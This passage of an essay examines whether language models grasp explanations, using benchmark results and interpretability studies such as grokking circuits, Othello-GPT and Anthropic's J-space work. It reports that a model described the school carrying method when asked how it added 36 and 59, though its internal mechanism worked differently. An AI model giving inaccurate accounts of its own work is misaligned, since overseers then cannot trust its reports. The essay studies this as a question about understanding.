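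Out of 15 runs in each world, the models passed six in the F = mv world, six in a world with Aristotle's physics, and none in "Decay World", which has unfamiliar laws in four domains. In Decay World, they hardly ever got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got the ratio wrong by reverting to real physics. So they were better at the qualitative reasoning that de Regt values than at calculation. However, a model deserves little credit for the right direction if real physics gives the same one, as it does for the time the cart takes. Asking what the cart does when you stop pushing would reveal more.

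The models were also poor at checking their earlier work. When it contained an error, they labeled it error-free at least two-thirds of the time.

#### What the models have already read

Zhang invented these worlds because models are trained on so many physics textbooks that they could answer questions about real physics from memory. Researchers call it *contamination* when a test's questions or answers appear in the training data. The invented worlds probably differ in how well they prevent this. Physics teachers often sum up Aristotle's view of motion as speed being proportional to force, which is much like F = mv. The training data therefore probably included something similar to both of the worlds in which the models sometimes passed, but nothing similar to Decay World, where they always failed. But Decay World also has more rules to work out, so we can't tell how much of its difficulty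 comes from being new.

Contamination is also a matter of degree. A model that has never seen a particular question may have seen a thousand similar ones, like a pupil who has practised for an exam on inclined planes. We don't usually call such practice cheating, but we learn more about the pupil's grasp from a question that her exercises didn't cover.

### Definitions that a model can't apply

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could use the concepts they had defined. A model has *Potemkin understanding* if it correctly answers "keystone" questions about a concept, for example by defining it, but can't apply the concept. It might explain that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then complete such a verse with a word that doesn't rhyme. The term comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly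 built to impress Catherine the Great.

This kind of test measures the ability to apply a concept to cases, including recognising its instances, which Strevens identifies with grasp. Mancoridis and colleagues call the failure pervasive and conclude that researchers need to re-examine widely trusted benchmarks. Exams use a few questions to stand in for many others. This works fairly well for people, because someone who can define a rhyme scheme can usually also spot one. If models can often define a concept without recognising its instances, we can infer much less from their good exam results.

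A model's failure rate at applying concepts should leave out the concepts it can't define, and it should take account of guessing. Suppose a model correctly defines 90 concepts and then has to say, for each one, whether a passage is an example of it. If it gets 18 wrong, its error rate is 20%. If it had guessed, it would have gotten half of them wrong, so it makes 40% as many errors as it would by guessing. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who confused them would be off by a factor of two.

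There are two reasons to be cautious about what these failures show. First, people can also define concepts they can't apply, as Strevens's student does after memorising the definition of effective population. To show that the pattern is peculiar to machines, researchers would have to test people on the same definitions and tasks. Second, it can be unclear which concept a model has failed to grasp. Completing a verse takes some knowledge of how words sound, so a model that learned from written text might understand the ABAB scheme but be bad at rhyming.

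### Questions with no single right answer

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 what-if questions from ordinary life, such as what would have happened if people had never widely adopted smartphones. These questions can have more than one reasonable answer, so the researchers marked how well each model explained the consequences. The test therefore measures both anticipating the effects of a change and explaining them.

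GPT-5.4 marked the answers. It broke each one down into causal links and checked whether the text supported each link. It also marked each answer against requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two marks.

| Model | Causal links supported | Requirements met | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
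| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Wang and colleagues then looked for faults in the answers that scored below 60. The most common was a gap in the causal chain, which they found in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. Models also drifted from the premise, much as the models of 2023 had lapsed into base 10. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30 to 39% of the other models'.

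The scoring counts a causal link only if the answer states it, and it counts false links as well as true ones. Grimm's friend, who explained her lateness with the single word "traffic", would have scored zero for causal links. So a low score can mean that a model left out steps any reader could supply. The main results compare the models only with each other, so we can't tell from them whether an ordinary person would score 40 or 90. The top model also comes from the same company as the marker, which is a reason for caution, though the marker's final scores agreed fairly well with human markers' (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans).

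### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of AI, uses games to find out how well a model copes with unfamiliar rules. In its ARC-AGI-3 games, nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to learn what each move does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The player's moves are close to interventions in Woodward's sense because they bring about the changes the player sees. Somebody who only watched recordings couldn't make such interventions.

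*ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, two of the models Zhang tested, had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on these games a few weeks after their release. In September 2026, OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores come from a semi-private set of games, so the model is less likely to have seen the solutions.

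In the standard set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the system condenses long conversations. Whether the higher score is fair depends partly on what a test may provide. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet, who rules out set-ups that developers build for the test but accepts general settings available to all users.

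The games are equally unfamiliar in both set-ups, so Astra probably scored lower more because it lost track of what it had worked out than because it couldn't work it out. A person who had to begin each move by reading her own notes might also do badly.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games. When Astra could keep its reasoning, it needed fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and on average it needed about half as many. The number of moves matters because a player could also win by trying everything, but that would take a great many moves. In its notes, Astra wrote down the games' mechanisms as compact rules and planned which part to extend or shorten next. Wilkenfeld thinks a person who understands something can rebuild the rest from a short description, and Astra's notes look rather like such descriptions.

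ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it points out that the games have fixed goals and no element of chance. Winning them also doesn't require explaining anything, so they are better evidence about the modal account than about Hills's. A player might know exactly what each lever does but, like Lipton's man with the orrery, be unable to put it into words.

The earlier failure to learn unfamiliar games has therefore largely gone. In the spring of 2026, leading models could hardly learn such a game, but by September one of them could do so in fewer moves than a typical person. In tests published in July and August, GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries still slipped back into familiar rules, left gaps in explanations and overlooked their own errors. Neither Zhang nor Wang and colleagues tested Astra, so their results don't show whether it has the same faults. The Potemkin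 results are older, and they may be weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Some of the mistakes that make people doubt a model's understanding are ones hardly any human would make. In the Monty Hall problem, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show you a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins two-thirds of the time, because your first choice is right only a third of the time.

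*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) describes a new version of this problem that people and models answered very differently. It also describes "overshadowing", in which models give the standard answer to a problem because so much has been written about it, even after a small change has made that answer nonsensical. If the doors were made of glass, for example, you could see the car and choose it. If a model still worked out the probabilities and told you to switch, it would be natural to conclude that it had never grasped the original problem.

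The glass doors mainly test whether someone has read the question carefully, so a less absurd change gives better evidence of grasping. Suppose the host doesn't know where the car is and happens to reveal a goat. A third of the time, you have picked the car, and he is certain to reveal a goat. Two-thirds of the time, you have picked a goat, and he reveals the other goat in half of those cases, which makes another third. The two possibilities are equally likely, so switching wins only half the time. Many people who can explain the original problem get this wrong, though anyone who grasps why switching normally helps should be able to see that it depends on what the host knows.

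People can overlook details in a similar way. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. They grasp the story, and they correct themselves as soon as someone points out the name. We can treat models the same way. If a model gives the right answer once somebody mentions the glass, it could already reason about the case and had missed a detail. If it still can't apply the idea, it lacks something that Hills requires, whether or not a person would ever fail in the same way.

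Unfamiliar patterns of error make it harder to design a test. *Large language models and scientific discourse* predicts that models will soon match people's answers to the new version of the Monty Hall problem, and concludes that the intelligence is in the humans. If models improve only because people have written about the new version, a right answer will no longer be evidence of grasp. Researchers will then need another version, and they can't assume that a model that passes it would also pass the next. But people's writing about a problem doesn't explain how Astra learned the rules of games whose solutions it probably hadn't seen.

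Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that deep learning systems often have a "fractured" understanding. They have learned real regularities, but their competence is split into many pieces that each work within a limited range, with few general principles uniting them. He doesn't apply this directly to language models, because he thinks one must first ask whether they understand language and then, separately, whether this gives them an understanding of the world. Still, fractured understanding would explain how a language model could reason well in one invented world and badly in another.

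On the ability account, a fractured understanding could still be a partial grasp, because the abilities come in degrees. But if every piece were very small, the system would be more like Block's table than like Hills's person holding a ball, who can do many things with it. Further questions can show how far a model's competence extends. They can also help researchers find out whether two right answers come from the same piece, but a more direct way is to change something inside the model and see which answers change.

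## What happens inside language models when they infer correctly, 2022 to 2026

A language model that answers "95" when asked to add 36 and 59 could have memorised the answer. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100, and Shieber's calculation about long conversations doesn't rule out a table that small. To find out whether the model retrieved the answer or worked it out, researchers examine and alter the network's internal activity, an approach called *mechanistic interpretability*.

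### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this research to argue against the view that language models only match statistical patterns in text. They take understanding to consist in seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels of it:

1. *Conceptual understanding* connects the many descriptions and appearances of one thing.
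2. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, and keeps track of facts that change.
3. *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

Their main example of the first level comes from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. A network's activity is a long list of numbers, and a *feature* is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to something in the input. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a picture of the bridge or text about it in English or another language. The feature reached its highest levels only when the bridge was in the input. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

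This feature is very different from an entry in Block's table, because changing it affects conversations on any subject. It is less clear whether the feature *represents* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that any system that predicts text well will contain something that correlates with bridges, just as a climate model contains patterns that correspond to jet streams without understanding them. They answer that a feature represents a thing if it helps cause the model's successful behaviour concerning that thing, in a way that explains the success. But forcing the feature to ten times its maximum made the model say something false, so that experiment doesn't show that the feature contributes to success. Better evidence would be that switching the feature off made the model worse at answering questions about the bridge without changing its answers about other bridges.

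There are also doubts about the tool that found the feature, a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network trained to redescribe a model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable patterns from networks with random weights. Being able to name a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and researchers also need to intervene on the pattern.

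#### A board that the network never saw

The best evidence for the second level comes from a small network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. The captured discs change to the player's colour, so one move can change much of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to propose legal moves, even in games with an opening they had left out of its training.

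Researchers then trained *probes*, simple programs for reading a fact from a network's activity. The probes could identify which squares held a disc and whose it was. When the researchers edited the activity to represent a disc as the other colour, the network proposed moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used a representation of the board to choose its moves.

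Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, were less impressed by the networks they trained on Othello. After a little further training to report the whole board, the networks often reported it incorrectly, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks track only as much of the board as they need to find a legal move.

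However, what the networks had learned about the board still helped with other tasks, such as determining whether black or white had more discs. After further training, a network that had already learned to predict moves got this right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an identical network that started from scratch. It had evidently learned a good deal about the board, though not everything.

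### A network that learns to add

The third level of understanding matters most for grasping, because someone who has a general rule can use it to answer questions they have never seen. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a network from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It was trained to do *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock. The clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

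There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 50 comes after 49. It had over 200,000 adjustable weights, more than enough to memorise the training sums.

At first the model memorised its training sums, and it soon got all of them right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sort of delayed improvement *grokking*, after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

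By then the network was adding by turning numbers into angles:

1. It converts each number *a* into the angle 360*ka*/113 degrees, where *k* is a fixed whole number called a frequency, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the angles *A* and *B* of the two numbers using the formulas cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.
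3. It gives each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and *A* + *B*. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible.
4. It repeats this for five frequencies, adds up the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

If *k* is 1, the number 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3. They add up to 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37. The network does not need to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

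A single frequency would not reliably pick out the answer, since 36 and 38 are only 3.2 degrees from 37 and would score 0.998. The network's five frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, 37 scores 5 in total, while 36 and 38 each score about −2.

#### How the researchers found the method

Any correct method would have produced the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the network to learn which one it used. Its weights and activity followed repeating waves, and a formula of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Of its 512 artificial neurons, 433 each closely followed a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network's errors much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its measured error by 70%.

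They also used the frequencies to see when the method developed. The network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Between then and pass 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric method, though its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the answers it had memorised. So for thousands of passes, anyone who tested the network on new sums would have thought it had only a lookup table, when it had already built much of a general method.

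The training included a penalty for large weights, which favoured the trigonometric method because it needed smaller weights overall than memorising did. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never switched from memorising to the trigonometric method. This fits Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is a kind of compression. But other training settings produce different circuits for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of how training reliably produces the circular representations from random starting weights.

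Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, but that seems too generous. Unlike the lookup table, the network infers its answers, but it has only a small part of the range of abilities that Hills or Grimm would look for. It can't compute 100 + 50 on a clock with 12 hours, because its input has no place for a different number of hours. It also can't follow or give an explanation of why the answer is 37.

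### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A network can also generalise to new cases without finding the principle behind them. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained their shape by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to see whether learning to predict orbits would lead it to Newton's law.

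The network's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system. Its answers for the other positions were poor. They also trained it to report forces in thousands of simulated systems and used software to find a formula that fitted its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. The other four samples each gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a predictor with direct access to the masses and positions, so the task was possible.

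They ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it, unlabelled, at ten of those times, and had to fill in the remaining forces. In the researchers' example, the planet is at one point 26.06 units across and 7.01 units down from the sun, so its squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728. The force there is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. By Newton's law, the force multiplied by the squared distance stays the same throughout the orbit, and here that product is 0.0212. At the final position, the squared distance is about 657, so the force must be 0.0212/657, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

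Most of the models' answers were poor, though Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the training data of all three. This looks like another case of Potemkin understanding, although the models first had to infer that the quantity was a force, and the test covered only five solar systems.

#### Two ways to predict a planet

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own arbitrary symbol. The network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and did so imperfectly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

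Liu and colleagues gave similar networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100, the network behaved like Kepler, in that probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only the last two, probes could read the force better than the dimensions.

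Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. Over a short time Δ*t*,

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δ*t*².

Without any force on it, a planet would move the same distance in the same direction at each time step, and gravity changes that motion. To predict the next position from only two earlier ones, a network therefore has to compute something very close to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit a curve to them and extend it.

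The networks that fitted ellipses made *smaller* errors on ordinary orbits. But if a collision knocked the planet onto a new path, an ellipse based mostly on positions from before the collision would be wrong, whereas a network that used the force could predict the new path correctly once it had two positions from after the collision. The network that predicts ordinary orbits best may therefore be worse at answering what-if questions. Liu and colleagues only speculate that finding the force would help with unfamiliar cases like this. They also relied on probes, which can detect only what researchers think to look for and can't show that the network uses it.

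### How Claude adds 36 and 59

These networks learned a single task, but researchers have found similar methods in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and proposed that they add by a clock-like method. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The module also uses circular representations. One of the paper's examples is finding the month six months after August. August is month 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 − 12 = 2, so the answer is February.

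In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz, several mechanisms worked at the same time. One estimated the sum at about 92, another found that it ended in 5, and a third found that it ended in 95. Together they produced the answer, 95. The estimate and the final digit would have been enough, since 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. But the estimate has to be fairly accurate, because an estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

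So the model didn't look up the whole sum, though it may well have looked up part of it. There are only 100 pairs of single digits, and a model could easily store the last digit of each sum. A method for addition can include a small lookup table, as it does when children memorize that 6 + 9 is 15 and use this fact to add longer numbers.

#### A different account of the method

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the model was asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had in fact used a different method. It presumably learned to add from one part of its training and to describe adding from another, since people have often written down the school method.

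The model's account still correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but it is wrong about how the model did the sum. Hills requires people to be able to explain why something is so, not to report their own thinking accurately. People can be wrong about their thinking too. Someone who says she carried the 1 may have added 60 to 36 and taken 1 away.

But the mismatch is a problem for the idea that all six of Hills's abilities should come from a thinker's hold on a single link, which was the most promising way to exclude Block's table. The model's answer seems to come from one set of mechanisms and its explanation from another. If researchers damaged the mechanism that estimates the sum, the model might get sums wrong and still describe carrying perfectly. By contrast, if a pupil who really adds by carrying had a mistaken belief about when to carry, it would affect both her sums and her explanations.

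This result comes from one small model doing easy sums, so it is weak evidence about how larger models explain house fires or planetary motion. It does show that we can't learn how a model reached its answer from a good explanation alone, although teachers usually assume they can when they ask pupils to explain their working.

### How far models resemble a lookup table

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from word-for-word memorisation to general methods. They cite a study by Merullo and colleagues, who distinguished the weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind made a model worse at reciting its training text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a passage supplied with the question.

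Some of this memorisation is unavoidable, because nobody can work out from general principles that Marie Curie was a physicist. The important question is whether the system can use the stored fact elsewhere. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a model can link its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for San Francisco, so that the bridge's location is available whenever it is needed.

A shortcut can also override a general method that a model has. In work that Beckmann and Queloz cite, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of a *syllogism*, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. But the models were less likely to accept a valid syllogism when it concluded that some apples are institutions than when it concluded that all apples are fruits. Other mechanisms were responding to the content and overwhelmed the circuit.

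People also tend to judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut and overrule it, and try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. They doubt that models have much ability to find new principles after training, and cite models' difficulties with ARC's puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken that evidence, though the scores don't show what happened inside the model.

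On an ability account, the importance of this mixture depends on how often the shortcuts override the logical circuit. A model whose logical circuit determined its answer for nearly every argument would be a reliable reasoner with an occasional bias, as many people are. If the circuit determined the answer only when the conclusion was believable anyway, the model would contain the right method but have hardly any of the ability the method should provide.

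## Which accounts a language model could satisfy without consciousness

Of the main accounts of grasping, only the phenomenal theory explicitly requires consciousness. The others require abilities, representations or well-founded beliefs, and a language model could in principle have any of these without being conscious. But philosophers state some of these requirements with words such as "see", "control" and "know", which may imply consciousness.

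| Account | What a model would have to do or contain | Does the condition mention consciousness? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal (Grimm) | Anticipate how an outcome would change if its cause were different | Only if "seeing" the dependence is an experience | How far its answers hold up in unfamiliar cases |
| Intelligibility (de Regt) | Work out a theory's qualitative consequences without exact calculation | No | Whether a theory can have value for a model |
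| Manipulability (Wilkenfeld) | Contain a representation that it could usefully modify | No | What makes an internal state a representation |
| Abilities (Hills) | Follow and give explanations, and reason from them in new cases | No | Whether one link underlies all the abilities |
| Explanatory knowledge (Khalifa, Sliwa) | Believe the correct explanation on good grounds | No | Whether its beliefs are stable and well founded |
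| Recognition (Strevens) | Identify instances of a property unaided | No | What counts as aid |
| Phenomenal (Bourget) | Have experiences of what the explanation describes | Yes | Whether models are conscious, and of what |

### Seeing how things depend, and using a theory

On the modal account, a model that grasps why a house burned down can anticipate what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose the wire could safely carry 15 amps and a fault sent 25 amps through it. A 10-amp fuse would have cut off the current and saved the house, but a 30-amp fuse would have let the wire overheat. A model that only associated fuses with safety would give the same answer about both. A model that reliably answered such questions correctly would have the ability that Grimm described in 2011. It would not need to have ever changed a fuse, just as astronomers can understand comets without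 being able to move them.

Grimm's later talk of "seeing" how things depend on each other is the only part of this account that might require consciousness. But the only advantage he claimed for seeing over mere assent was that it lets someone anticipate changes, which a language model can also do.

De Regt's definition of intelligibility implicitly requires something different, which is that the user of a theory cares about something. It refers to the *value* that scientists attribute to a theory's qualities, and something that cares about nothing can't value a theory in the ordinary sense. We could reasonably drop this requirement, because a theory can be easier or harder for a model to use whether or not the model cares. De Regt already makes intelligibility relative to the user's skills, so a theory with thousands of variables might be intelligible to a model but not to any physicist.

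### What makes an internal state a representation

Wilkenfeld's account requires a representation *of* the wiring, not just a structure that helps produce the right sentences about it. Some philosophers think a genuine concept must also be something one can misapply. Beckmann and Queloz discuss two ways a model could meet this condition. On one view, it is enough that people can judge its uses of the concept right or wrong, as they do during and after training.

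On the other view, the internal state must have the function of representing something, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière (2025), who argue that training gives a model's states such functions because it selects them for their effects. If so, when researchers amplified Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude responded that it was the bridge, the model was misapplying a concept and not just producing odd text.

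Neither view requires consciousness, but both have opponents. Searle would say that a program shaped by training is still only a program. Bourget favours a "consciousness-first approach to mental representation". On a strong version of that approach, all representation would ultimately depend on experience, so an unconscious model would have no representations of its own. Wilkenfeld's account would then require consciousness, even though his definition doesn't mention it.

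### Whether control needs an agent

Hills says that a person who grasps an explanatory link has it under her control, like a ball in her hand. Hills clearly means more than the control a thermostat has over a room's temperature, which doesn't require wanting anything. In a modest sense, a system controls information if it can use it, combine it with other information or hold it back, depending on the task. In a stronger sense, only an agent with purposes can control anything. Smith's account of understanding needs control in something like the stronger sense, because it requires the ability to form rational intentions.

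In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence of the modest kind of control in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for information that the model is ready to put into words. As a model processes text, its activity passes through a series of layers, and it chooses its next word from the activity in the last one. The researchers measured how a small change in an earlier layer would affect the last layer, at that point in the text or later:

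J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activity in layer ℓ and h_final is the activity in the last layer. They averaged over 1,000 pieces of text to find out what the activity disposes the model to say in general, as opposed to what it leads to in one particular text. This gave them a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. They call the part of the model's activity that consists of a few such patterns the *J-space*.

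The researchers searched only for things the model could say, but they found that it also uses them in its reasoning without saying them. When the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also published by Anthropic, includes a response in which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe an experiment on control. The model read about a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told to name either the country or a different one. When researchers removed the pattern for France from the earlier J-space layers, the model could still name France, but when told to name a different country, it failed about five times as often as before. It evidently needed that representation to avoid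 giving the obvious answer.

In another response, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that models might also use the J-space to weigh options against their goals, which would be closer to what Smith requires. They treat agency as separate from phenomenal consciousness, so grasping may not require consciousness even if it requires agency.

Another experiment bears on whether all of Hills's abilities could come from a model's hold on a single link. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its J-space pattern for Spanish with the one for French. Its answers then named French as the language of the passage, "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when the model only had to continue the text, it still wrote in Spanish.

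One representation therefore contributed to several different answers. This is much more like holding a ball than what Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added two numbers one way and described using a different method. But Spanish is a concept, not an explanatory link. To test Hills's condition, researchers would have to alter a model's representation of the *connection* between the wiring and the fire, and then check whether its explanation of this fire and its judgments about other houses changed together.

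The results don't seem to be limited to Claude. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that he reproduced the main ones on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but he thinks the J-space only approximates it. For instance, the method finds patterns only for concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary.

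### Belief and evidence

Khalifa and Sliwa require knowledge, which normally takes a belief and good grounds for it. Bourget himself holds that believing or knowing something doesn't require having it in consciousness, so his theory gives no reason to deny that an unconscious model could know an explanation.

On one common view, believing that the wiring caused the fire means being disposed to speak, reason and act as if it did. A model can have such dispositions, but they must be fairly stable to count as belief. If a model named the wiring as the cause when the fire officer asked and a cigarette when the insurer asked, we couldn't say which explanation it believed.

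A model's grounds for its beliefs are harder to assess. Most of what it has learned about fires comes from human writing, but people also learn most of their science from others. Khalifa cares more about whether someone can tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. A model could do this by comparing the state of the house with what petrol or a dropped cigarette would have left behind. But if it gave up the correct explanation whenever a user confidently blamed arson, its belief could easily have been false. It would then lack knowledge by Khalifa's standard, even if it reasoned flawlessly from whichever explanation it accepted.

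Strevens wouldn't count this against its grasp. He thinks knowledge requires a belief to be secure, whereas grasp requires *perspicacity*, meaning roughly that the thinker has a clear hold on what the belief is about. In his view, a belief can have either quality without the other. He doesn't defend this claim at length, but it fits the case of the reader of Boltzmann who follows the explanation of gas pressure without having heard any evidence for molecules. If Strevens is right, a gullible model could grasp an explanation that it doesn't know.

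### Recognition without help

Strevens says that the ability to recognise something counts towards grasp only if it doesn't rely on "help from other agents". This rule allows other people to teach you an ability that you then use on your own, so learning almost entirely from text written by people does not disqualify a language model.

However, a model that only receives text may also need someone to observe things and choose which features to describe. If you tell it that an animal has fur, barks and wags its tail, it will say that this is a dog, but you looked at the animal and picked out those features. The model is then in much the same position as the people who scanned photographs of particle tracks that physicists had prepared for them.

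This problem doesn't arise in arithmetic, where a model can find out for itself that 51 is 3 × 17. Models that accept images need less help identifying dogs, though they still depend on people to supply the photographs, and a model that could point a camera would need even less. Strevens might not require a camera, because he thinks it is enough to know how to use a detector if you came across one. It is an open question whether a model trained only on text could work out how to interpret a camera's signals, as his ancient Greek could have worked out how to use a microscope.

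Strevens requires a link between thinking about a property and recognising it because of his example of the made-up word "thrime". His more realistic example is chicken sexers, who sort chicks into males and females by tiny differences they are barely aware of noticing. They understand perfectly well what a male chicken is, but their sorting skill contributes almost nothing to that understanding.

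Suppose a model learned to recognize photographs of dangerous wiring by some quirk of the images, and this skill was unconnected to the representations it used in conversations about wiring. The model would be like a chicken sexer who had never learned what male and female mean. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to both pictures and descriptions of the bridge, is much closer to what Strevens requires.

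He concludes that grasp is mostly "epistemic dexterity", which an unconscious system could have in abundance. He also describes grasp as bringing "a familiarity, even an intimacy" with its subject, which sounds like experience, but he explains this familiarity entirely in terms of the ability to tell things apart.

### Bourget on language models

People often say that a language model understood their question, and few of them think the computers running it are conscious. Bourget considers the objection that understanding must therefore be independent of consciousness. He replies that what we naturally say about these systems is irrelevant, because developers design them to mimic human abilities, not to resemble human minds deeply. He compares what we say about them to the opinions of people who know no biology and think whales are fish.

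He also answers a second objection, that consciousness can't be doing anything important in us because models reason so well without it. He says we might as well conclude that calcium ions do nothing in neurons because AI models don't have any.

That is a good answer, but calcium is an awkward comparison for someone who thinks that grasping requires consciousness. Neurons need calcium to do arithmetic, but nobody concludes that computers, which work without it, can't really add. Similarly, people may need consciousness to grasp things even if other systems could do so without it.

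Bourget's reply to the first objection works only if "grasp" is like "fish", a word for things that share an inner nature. Other words group things by what they do. Birds and aeroplanes both have wings, though the wings are made of different materials. "Grasp" entered this subject as a word of the second kind, naming whatever connects a person with a correct explanation so that she understands. Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding in roughly this way when they ask whether anything inside a model does the job that concepts and principles do for people.

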